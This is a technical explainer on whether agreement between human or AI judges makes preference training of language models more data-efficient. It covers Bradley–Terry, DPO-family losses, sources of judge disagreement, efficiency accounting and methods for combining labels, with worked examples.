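# Does agreement between judges make preference training of language models more data-efficient?

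## What preference training learns from, and three ways to count efficiency

Preference training teaches a language model which answers people prefer. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on example answers, and only then train it on comparisons, each of which consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better one marked. Comparisons cost money because a person or a machine has to make each one, so researchers look for ways to get the same improvement from fewer. One proposal is to ask several judges about every pair and train only on the pairs where they agree. Whether this saves anything depends on why the judges disagree and on what counts as a saving.

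### Pairs, judges and the Bradley–Terry model

The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A judge decides which answer is better, and one judge's decision on one pair is a label. The judge may be a person, often a paid crowdworker who reads both answers side by side, or a general language model prompted to pick the better answer. It may also be a reward model, a network that scores each answer separately and chooses the one with the higher score. The gap between the two scores is the judge's margin. The model that learns from the labels is the policy.

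Most training methods connect labels to quality through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

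Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a concise one a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 labels go to the detailed answer. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give an even split, and a difference of 3 gives a split of about 95 to 5.

So under the Bradley–Terry model, even judges with identical tastes will sometimes disagree. If two such judges each independently pick the detailed answer with probability 0.73, they will both pick it 53% of the time and both reject it 7% of the time, so they will agree on about 61% of such pairs. The model assumes that all judges share one reward scale, so it treats every split verdict as noise, even when the judges have different tastes.

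### From labels to a trained policy

The older way to use the labels has two steps. Developers fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with (the reference model). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: under the drift penalty, the best policy for any reward equals the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled to sum to one, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy π, the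 reference model and the pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

*y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. Both probabilities are for an answer to the given prompt, and *h*, which acts as the reward, is the log of their ratio, scaled by β. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest when the policy's ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the label is correct, but a wrong label gives a policy that already ranks the pair correctly a large push in the wrong direction.

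*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token, which removes the reference model and the built-in effect of length. It also requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed target γ, a training setting unrelated to any judge's margin. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses single answers that a judge has marked desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It moves the reward of desirable answers above a common reference point and the reward of undesirable ones below it. Its training signal fades for answers whose reward under the current policy is extremely high or low, which often include mislabelled answers.

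The losses also treat contradictory labels differently. Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A and 40% favour answer B, β is 1, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem then implies that the ideal DPO policy favours B less strongly than the reference model does, but still produces B more often than A, because 0.6 × 0.3 is less than 0.4 × 0.5. With β at 0.1, the policy would produce B more often only if the reference model favoured B by more than about 58 to 1. A KTO update with equal weights on good and bad answers raises A relative to B at either value of β.

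It is less clear how much the choice of loss matters in practice. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on one chat benchmark, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that SimPO scored about one point lower than DPO on average across a wider set of tests. The labels probably matter more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, cites a comparison in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while changing the algorithm improved them by 2.5%.

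### Why judges disagree

In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) give an example of how two competent judges can disagree. A prompt asks for a creative story and gets two good answers, one rich in detail and the other concise and direct. Judge 1 picks the detailed story and Judge 2 picks the concise one. The disagreement could come from random error, a systematic bias or a real difference in taste, and the labels look the same in every case.

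Two judges may disagree because one of them made a mistake, since people do not repeat their own verdicts very reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same side 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The lower figure is not far above chance, though it comes from only 29 comparisons, 17 of which matched.

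AI judges are also inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the same model's majority. About a third of the pairs produced no flips, while one produced 56%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of this variation may come from sensitivity to position rather than chance. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), which used different questions, the most consistent of three AI judges gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Asking again and taking the majority verdict is an easy way to reduce random error of this sort. In Yagubyan's data, a majority over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict with 95% probability on average.

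Asking the same judge again does not remove its bias. If Judge 1 favours long answers, or whichever answer comes first, it will do so every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so a judge can be very consistent and still be biased.

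Length used to be the more notorious bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, padded answers by rephrasing list items without adding information. Two of their three AI judges preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. In Norman and colleagues' 2026 test, the correlation between length and verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge, though the test used only one rubric. Human labels may still be biased towards length, as *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that voters on a public chatbot leaderboard still favour verbose and heavily formatted answers. Biases matter for any scheme built on agreement because judges can share them. If both judges favour length, they agree on the detailed story, and an agreement filter, which keeps only the pairs where all judges concur, keeps that label.

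The remaining possibility is that neither judge has made a mistake and their tastes differ. Judge 1 likes elaborate stories, while Judge 2 likes lean ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) models this with types of user who each have their own reward. In its example about summaries, a third of users give long ones a reward of 4 and short ones 0, a third do the reverse, and a third mildly prefer a medium length. Under Bradley–Terry, each of the first two groups picks its favourite over the opposite extreme about 98% of the time, yet the pooled labels for long against short split exactly 50–50. Anyone who saw only the pooled labels would conclude that the summaries were equally good and the judges were guessing. DPO on the pooled labels ranks the medium summary first, although no group feels strongly about it and its average reward over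 all users (1) is lower than that of the long or the short one (1.33).

Such differences seem to be common on open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered many human labels for each pair of answers to such questions and often found people divided over which answer was better. But not every stable disagreement is a matter of taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the two are answering different questions. They also argue that people often give a rating without having a preference. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

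With only one label per judge, researchers cannot tell these causes apart. Repeating the question reveals random error, and swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them reveals some biases. Differences that remain after both checks may reflect taste. Most datasets include neither check. When researchers split the labels in these datasets into consensus labels, which every judge gives, and individual labels, which are one judge's labels on a contested pair, the individual labels therefore mix random errors, biases and tastes in unknown proportions.

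### Pairs, labels and total cost

Efficiency is the policy's improvement divided by the resources used to get it, which can be counted in at least three reasonable ways. Efficiency per pair divides the improvement by the number of preference pairs in training. Efficiency per label divides it by the number of verdicts the developer bought, including those on pairs that training never used. Efficiency per total cost divides it by the combined cost of generating the answers, judging them and training the policy.

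A hypothetical example shows how much these counts can differ. A developer generates two answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In one run, a single judge labels every pair and the policy trains on all of them. In the other, two judges label every pair, agree on 6,000, and the policy trains only on those. Suppose both policies gain 12 points in win rate, generating the answers costs $100, training costs 1 cent per pair, and a label costs 0.1 cents from an AI judge or 50 cents from a person.

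| | One judge, all pairs | Two judges, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Labels bought | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Pairs in training | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Gain in win rate (points) | 12 | 12 |
| Gain per 1,000 pairs | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain per 1,000 labels | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Total cost with AI judges (dollars) | 210 | 180 |
| Total cost with human judges (dollars) | 5,200 | 10,160 |

The agreement filter is two-thirds more efficient per pair but only half as efficient per label. It lowers total cost slightly with AI judges and raises it a lot with human judges. The second judge adds 10,000 labels, and the filter removes 4,000 pairs from training, so filtering saves money only if a label costs less than 0.4 times as much as training on a pair, or 0.4 cents at these prices.

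The label prices are invented but plausible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid 14 dollars an hour for sessions of about half an hour with 15 pairs to judge, or roughly 50 cents a pair, although the sessions included other work. The AI judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost between 0.15 and 5 dollars per million input tokens in April 2026. If a comparison takes 1,500 tokens, a label costs between 0.02 and 0.75 cents, so even with AI judges, filtering would cost more than not filtering at the highest of these prices.

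Gain per pair also favors small datasets. The first thousand pairs usually improve a policy more than the tenth thousand, so almost any subset looks efficient by this measure, even a random one. The informative control is to train on a single judge's labels for 6,000 randomly chosen pairs. If that run also gained 12 points, the agreement between the judges would have contributed nothing, and 4,000 of the original pairs would have been unnecessary.

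### How researchers measure the improvement

Four benchmarks account for many of the results on chat quality and instruction following:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answers with its own. The length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced, estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long.
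- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts from real users, and an AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer in both orders.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

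AI judges therefore produce the scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. A policy trained on AI judges' labels can gain on these benchmarks by giving better answers, or by learning habits that the training judges and the benchmark's judge happen to rate highly. Such habits can raise scores considerably. When Dubois and colleagues prompted a GPT-4 model to be as detailed as possible instead of concise, its uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but changing the prompt still made a difference of nearly ten points. IFEval avoids this problem by using programs instead of a judge, but a program that counts words can't determine which of two good stories is better.

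## How judges' labels are separated and combined

When several judges label the same pairs of answers, their verdicts form a grid with one row per pair and one column per judge. Most training losses need a simpler input, usually one chosen and one rejected answer per row. Some methods simplify the grid by separating the labels that the judges share from those specific to one judge. Others merge the columns into a single label, probability or score.

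### The unanimity split

Suppose *M* judges label every pair. Let *z<sub>ij</sub>* be +1 if judge *j* prefers the first answer in pair *i*, and −1 if judge *j* prefers the second. The consensus set *C* holds the pairs that all judges order the same way, and *D<sub>j</sub>* holds judge *j*'s individual labels:

$$C = \{\, i : z_{i1} = z_{i2} = \dots = z_{iM} \,\}, \qquad D_j = \{\, (i, z_{ij}) : i \notin C \,\}$$

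An agreement filter trains on *C* alone. The single-judge baseline trains on both *C* and *D<sub>j</sub>*, so it includes every consensus label. The filter can beat the baseline only if judge *j*'s individual labels make the model worse, or if they improve it too little to justify the extra pairs.

With two judges, *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> contain the same pairs with opposite labels. With three judges, two still agree on every split pair, so the filter discards a majority label. Adding a judge can shrink *C* but never enlarge it, so whether a pair counts as consensus depends partly on how many judges the developer uses.

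Random error also shrinks *C*. If each judge independently picks the better answer with probability *p*, all *M* judges agree with probability *p<sup>M</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>M</sup>*. In the Bradley–Terry example of detailed and concise answers, *p* is 0.73, so the chance of agreement falls from 61% with two judges to 41% with three and 21% with five. Five judges with identical tastes would put about four in five such pairs into the split set, where their mistakes would look like personal preferences.

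### Common rewards with personal deviations

Statisticians have an older approach that splits the reward instead of the dataset. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *From Social to Individuals*, give every judge a common score for each answer plus a personal deviation from it. In the Bradley–Terry version, the chance that judge *u* prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

$$P_u(i \succ j) = \sigma\big((\theta_i + \delta_i^u) - (\theta_j + \delta_j^u) + b^u\big)$$

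Here θ is the common score, δ<sup>u</sup> is the judge's deviation from it, and *b<sup>u</sup>* is the judge's constant bias towards one side of the screen. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines effects common to all judges with effects that vary from judge to judge. It extends HodgeRank, a method that divides comparisons into one overall ranking and a remainder of cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) that no ranking can fit. Unlike HodgeRank, the mixed-effects model attributes the cycles to particular judges.

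Xu and colleagues assume that most judges follow the common ranking and a few depart from it strongly. Their algorithm starts with every deviation at zero and adds the largest ones first, and the analyst stops it before it begins to fit noise. Among the occupations in a set of film ratings, farmers, tradesmen and artists departed most from the common taste. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016), an earlier version of the method, used the position term to identify an annotator who had clicked the left-hand option all 148 times. Under a unanimity split, that annotator alone could have kept any pair whose better answer was on the right out of the unanimous set.

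Judges can also differ in how sharply they distinguish better answers from worse ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability without knowing the right answers. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas by modeling a judge's score for an answer as the consensus score times that judge's sensitivity to the consensus, plus a structured residual.

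In their example, a coding expert and two general-purpose judges compare three answers. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The expert's scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, while each general-purpose judge's scores are −0.5, 1.25 and −0.75. In the pooled labels, A beats B only 31% of the time, and collecting more labels only makes B's lead more certain. Changing the judges' sensitivities cannot fix this, because it rescales the consensus scores without changing their order. The full model keeps B as the panel's consensus choice and represents the expert's preference for A separately.

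The unanimity split handles this example badly if each judge gives one verdict per pair. By the same scores, all three judges pick B over A 27% of the time, although the expert really prefers A. They all pick A over C only 29% of the time, although all three really prefer A. A pair on which the judges truly differ therefore enters the consensus set with a single winner almost as often as one on which they agree.

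However, these models are hard to apply to ordinary preference data. Yu and colleagues' method needs repeated comparisons, and their main analysis requires each judge's comparisons to link all the items together. This is feasible for a few dozen chatbots. But a training set usually has new answers for every prompt, so nothing links one pair to the next, and the deviations have to depend on features of the answers. One simple compromise is partial pooling, in which annotators share most of a model and each gets a small correction. *PEBS* (2026) corrects each annotator's reward scale and statistically shrinks the corrections to limit noise. Without such corrections, a pooled reward model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real rater.

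### Profiling judges by the attributes they favour

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) solve the problem of new answers by describing every pair of answers with the same 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked 21 AI judges for an overall verdict on each of 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each attribute. They then used logistic regression to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its attribute verdicts. The fitted weights are the judge's profile.

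The judges mostly agreed on which answer had more of each attribute but gave the attributes different weights. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better overall, but all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful. Each judge's weights were stable, as fits to separate halves of the judge's data matched closely (reliability of 0.911 to 0.986). The weights of different judges were less similar, with an average correlation of only 0.609.

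The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement, because it leaves out two judges with severe position bias and every attribute verdict that changed with the order of the answers. It also averages over attributes of very different difficulty. When judges picked different winners, some of their disagreement was about facts. In these cases, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

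A profile condenses a judge's individual labels into weights that also predict verdicts on new pairs. Stable weights are good evidence against random error, but they can't distinguish bias from taste, because a large weight on verbosity could reflect either. The weights can also be refitted to someone else's standard. When Cao and colleagues refitted them to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges they tried when they used 256 labels per data source, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four when they used the full training set.

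### What repeated labels and judge identities add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations in which many labels from unnamed judges would split evenly on a pair of answers. Every judge may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form may require a choice. The sensible responses are, respectively, to average out the noise, to personalise the model, and to ask a better question. More labels of the same kind would not show which situation applies, because all three produce the same 50–50 split.

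Asking the same judge again does help. Let *q* be the probability that a given judge picks the first answer, which may vary from judge to judge. Two different judges disagree with probability 2*q̄*(1 − *q̄*), where *q̄* is the average of *q*. One judge asked twice disagrees with their own first verdict with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), averaged over judges. The difference depends only on how much the judges vary:

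$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Lasting differences between people can be estimated from the gap between how often different judges disagree and how often judges contradict their own earlier choices. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50% and the gap is zero. If judges are evenly split and never change their minds, different judges disagree half the time and the gap is 50 points. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants contradicted their own earlier choices 32% of the time. If different participants had disagreed on the same comparisons 40% of the time (a made-up figure), 8 of those 40 points would reflect lasting differences between people, and the other 32 would be inconsistency. Repeating comparisons cannot distinguish judges who choose at random from judges who have no preference, but letting judges abstain can.

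The repeated verdicts have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. People who remember their first answer will look more decided than they are. An AI judge set to choose its most likely output every time will almost always repeat its first verdict, even if that verdict was arbitrary. Lasting disagreement also includes stable biases, although changing the order of the answers between repeats removes position bias. Estimating the gap for one pair takes many labels. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per question, so a real project would have to average over many pairs.

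Judge identities provide similar information with less labeling. If judges who pick the longer answer in one pair also tend to pick the longer answer in another, independent random errors cannot explain the pattern. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO, and need only pairs of labels from the same person on different prompts. They train a model to predict the two labels jointly, use its predictions to estimate how much users' rewards vary, and use that estimate to correct the loss. One label per judge per pair can therefore separate lasting differences from noise on average over a dataset, provided each label is linked to its judge. It cannot do so for a single pair, and the unanimity split works on individual pairs.

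### Three judges and six pairs

To compare the rules for combining labels, suppose each pair has a better answer, Judge 1 picks it 90% of the time, Judges 2 and 3 each pick it 60% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority | Unanimity | Weighted vote (probability of A) | Soft label (vote share for A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A (0.95) | 1.00 |
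| 2 | A | A | B | A | discard | A (0.90) | 0.67 |
| 3 | A | B | B | B | discard | A (0.80) | 0.33 |
| 4 | B | A | A | A | discard | B (0.20) | 0.67 |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | B | B (0.05) | 0.00 |
| 6 | B | A | B | B | discard | B (0.10) | 0.33 |

The developer pays for 18 labels under every rule. Majority vote, weighting and soft labels each give six training pairs, while unanimity gives two. Pairs 3 and 4 matter most because majority vote and weighting choose opposite winners for them.

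### Majority vote

A majority vote turns each row into one ordinary preference pair and discards the vote count and the judges' names, so the training loss doesn't distinguish pair 1 from pair 2. If three judges are independent and each picks the better answer 73% of the time, their majority vote picks it 82% of the time.

Majority voting assumes that judges are about equally accurate and equally likely to make either kind of mistake. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for judges who share one error rate below one half, majority voting matches the best possible rule whenever each of the two labels is correct at least as often as a judge is wrong. Preference data easily meet this condition if the developer shuffles the order of the answers, because the better answer then comes first half the time.

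The rule can fail, however, when judges share a position bias. Suppose three judges see the answers in the same order, and each picks the first answer 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Two votes for the first answer and one for the second then multiply the odds that the first is better by 0.9/0.4 twice and by 0.1/0.6 once, for a total factor of 0.84. The second answer is therefore more likely to be better, even though it lost the vote. Showing the answers to each judge in a separate random order avoids this problem.

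### Unanimity

Requiring unanimity leaves fewer pairs, but their labels are more reliable. With three independent judges who are each right 73% of the time, it keeps 41% of the pairs, and 95% of the labels it keeps are correct. Each remaining pair takes 7.3 labels on average instead of three. The discarded pairs may include some with a real majority preference, and the developer no longer sees which judge dissented.

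The labels it keeps also exaggerate how much better the chosen answer is. If judge *u*'s reward difference between two answers is Δ<sub>u</sub>, the odds of that judge choosing the first are exp(Δ<sub>u</sub>). Multiplying over *M* independent judges gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big) = \exp(M \bar\Delta)$$

So consensus labels follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward difference is *M* times the judges' average. Shirali and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the difference in *h* inside the DPO loss by *M* and giving split pairs a loss of zero. The policy then learns the average reward.

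In an example about summaries from Shirali and colleagues, three groups' reward differences for long against medium are 3, −1 and −1, which sum to 1. When one user from each group labels the pair, unanimous verdicts therefore favour the long summary by 2.7 to 1, in line with its higher average reward, while a majority vote favours the medium one 55% of the time. The three users are unanimous only about 9% of the time, so each usable pair takes about 32 labels. They also prove that with more than three types of user, no loss of this direct kind that uses the split pairs is guaranteed to recover the average reward.

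They tested the corrected loss by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from three simulated users with different preferences about answer length. The policy ranked answers in the same order as the average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO trained on one random user's label per pair. However, they kept drawing labels for each pair until all three users agreed, so the gain is per pair and required many more labels.

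Real panels benefit less from unanimity than independent judges would. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, 2026) had three AI judges compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences and checked the verdicts against human ones. The individual judges matched the human verdicts 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time. Majority vote matched them 79.0% of the time, less often than the best single judge, and unanimous verdicts 83.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, majority vote would have reached about 87% and unanimous verdicts about 98%. Either the judges made the same mistakes or the human labels were noisy.

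On the question of which correction was more faithful to the original meaning, unanimity was worse than a single judge. The panel's unanimous verdicts matched the human ones 56.1% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts alone matched 68.5% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini scored 39.5%, worse than guessing, and requiring its agreement removed many of the good labels.

Ryu and colleagues also had four people judge 50 pairs that the filter had kept and 50 that it had discarded. At least three of the four agreed on 31 of the kept pairs and 19 of the discarded ones. The AI label matched theirs on 24 of those 31 kept pairs and 11 of those 19 discarded ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that the filter removes mostly ambiguous pairs, along with some clear ones whose majority label was right.

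### Weighting judges by accuracy

If some judges are better than others, their votes should count for more. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates a result by Nitzan and Paroush from 1982: when errors are independent and each judge's accuracy *p<sub>j</sub>* is known, the best rule adds up the votes with weights

$$w_j = \log \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}$$

Weighting judges' votes by their accuracy applies Bayes' rule on a log scale. A judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen label by 9, so the judge's weight is log 9, or 2.20. A judge who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that equally accurate judges get equal weights, which makes the weighted vote the same as a majority vote.

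In pair 3, Judge 1's weight of 2.20 for A exceeds the combined 0.81 for B, so the rule outputs A with a probability of 0.80. Weighting follows Judge 1 on all six pairs. With three judges and positive weights, either the heaviest judge outweighs the other two and decides every pair, or any two judges can outvote the third and the result is a majority vote. Here, Judge 1 outweighs the other two once its accuracy passes 69%. The other judges' labels then affect only the confidence in each verdict, so a developer who trains on hard labels could have saved the money spent on them. Weighting is more useful on larger panels.

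Setting the weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is. A developer can estimate each judge's accuracy from pairs with trusted labels, but for questions of taste it is not obvious whose label to trust.

### Dawid–Skene estimation

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way of estimating accuracy without any trusted labels in 1979. It alternates between two steps, a procedure that statisticians call expectation-maximisation:

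1. Start with a guess at the correct label for each pair, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with the current guesses, and estimate how often the judge picks the first answer when it is better and the second when it is better. These rates form the judge's confusion matrix.
3. Use the rates to recompute the probability that each answer is the better one, and return to step 2 until the numbers settle.

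The method produces an error profile for each judge and a probability for each pair, which the developer can round to a label or use directly. Because each judge has a separate error rate for each position, the method can correct for position bias. It assumes that every pair has one right answer and that judges err independently once that answer is fixed. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models, estimating reliabilities without labels and then applying log-odds weights.

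The method treats agreement with the panel as evidence of accuracy, which is misleading on the grid above. Judge 1 matches the majority on four pairs, while Judges 2 and 3 each match it on five. In a simplified version with one accuracy per judge, the estimates settle at 50% for Judge 1 and 79% for the other two, so Judge 1 gets no weight even though it is the best judge. Six pairs are far too few for a fair test, and the estimates would recover with enough data from independent judges. They may not recover if judges share errors, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports one dataset on which Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote of AI judges.

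A fixed error rate also poorly describes a judge who is good at code and bad at poetry. *Learning from Multiple Annotator Noisy Labels via Sample-wise Label Fusion* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) trains a network that outputs different judge weights and confusion matrices for every item. In a toy problem with two flawed annotators, training on one annotator's labels gave 66.5% accuracy, training on the other's gave 83.7%, and training on the fused labels gave 86.7%. Gao and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the corrected labels close to those the annotators gave, because the network could otherwise reach a perfect score by giving every item the same corrected label.

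Xu and colleagues object to any use of confusion matrices for preferences. When a judge compares two answers, an error rate implies that the judge sometimes votes by the common ranking and sometimes by its exact reverse. This doesn't describe a judge who always clicks on the left answer or one who has different taste.

### Soft labels and separate labels

Soft labels keep the vote split. If two of three judges prefer A, the training label is "A with probability 0.67". This discards only which judge cast which vote, and it assumes that the vote share is a good estimate of how often people would prefer A. With three judges the estimate is rough, since a 3–0 vote becomes a probability of 1. *VPO* (2024) uses a Bayesian estimate instead. With a uniform prior, *v* votes out of *n* give (*v* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a 3–0 vote becomes 0.8 and a 2–1 vote becomes 0.6, while 200 votes out of 300 stay close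 to 0.67.

There are two main ways to put a soft label into DPO. Let *p̂* be the probability for the favoured answer, and let *h* now stand for the policy's reward difference between the two answers. Conservative DPO takes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both, which simplifies to shrinking *h*:

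$$L_{\text{conservative}} = -\hat p \log \sigma(h) - (1-\hat p)\log \sigma(-h), \qquad L_{\text{geometric}} = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,h\big)$$

For a 2–1 vote and a policy with no preference yet, the conservative and geometric losses both push towards the favoured answer a third as strongly as ordinary DPO. The conservative loss stops pushing once the policy's implied preference for that answer reaches 67%, and at 80% it pushes the preference back down. The geometric loss keeps pushing it up, but more and more weakly. The geometric loss therefore suits cases where the dissenting vote was a mistake, while the conservative loss suits cases where a third of users really want the other answer.

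*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* favours its geometric loss over the conservative loss because the conservative loss can reproduce the training data too closely. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, where much of the data came from low-reward actions, the policy trained with the conservative loss gave the highest probability to a poor action, while the policy trained with the geometric loss moved to better ones. The geometric loss also did better in the paper's experiments with language models, but the soft labels there came from the probabilities of a single AI judge, not from a panel's votes.

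When the vote is tied, 2*p̂* − 1 is zero, so the pair has no effect on training under the geometric loss. Two judges can only agree or tie, so with a panel of two, the geometric loss on vote shares is exactly an agreement filter. With three judges, it weakens split pairs instead of removing them, and a 2–1 pair initially has a third of the effect of a unanimous one.

A developer could also skip aggregation and train on every label as a separate example, which turns the grid into 18 training pairs. Pair 2 has two votes for A and one for B, and the DPO losses for these three votes add up to three times the conservative DPO loss with *p̂* at 0.67. Separate training therefore has the same objective as conservative DPO on vote shares, but it uses three times as many training examples per pass.

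Either way, the pooled labels don't record which judge gave them, and they lead DPO to rank answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random user prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. This probability depends on which alternatives the developer included. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two equal groups of users, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% of the data reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. When they applied the Borda count to 1,519 opinion-survey questions, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking on 306.

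If each label comes with the judge's name, the developer can train one reward model per type of judge, average the models' scores and use the average to relabel every pair. This method uses the pairs on which judges disagree and still targets the average reward, but the developer has to train and store a separate model for each type of judge.

### Learned aggregators

The remaining option is to learn the combining rule from data. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) uses ten AI judges, each of which scores single answers on one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. It tests two types of aggregator, which learn to turn the ten scores into one overall score. A generalised additive model (GAM) fits a smooth curve to each judge's score and adds up the results, so an analyst can see what each judge contributes.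 A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can also learn interactions between scores, for example that clarity counts for less when an answer is false.

The target scores came from a large language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one persona drawn at random for each answer. On 2,000 answers, with a fifth held out for testing, the approaches explained these shares of the variance in the target (R²):

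| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| MLP | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues got more than half of their improvement over the plain mean just by rescaling the mean or the best judge's score with linear regression. The MLP, which can also learn interactions between judges' scores, did almost no better than the GAM.

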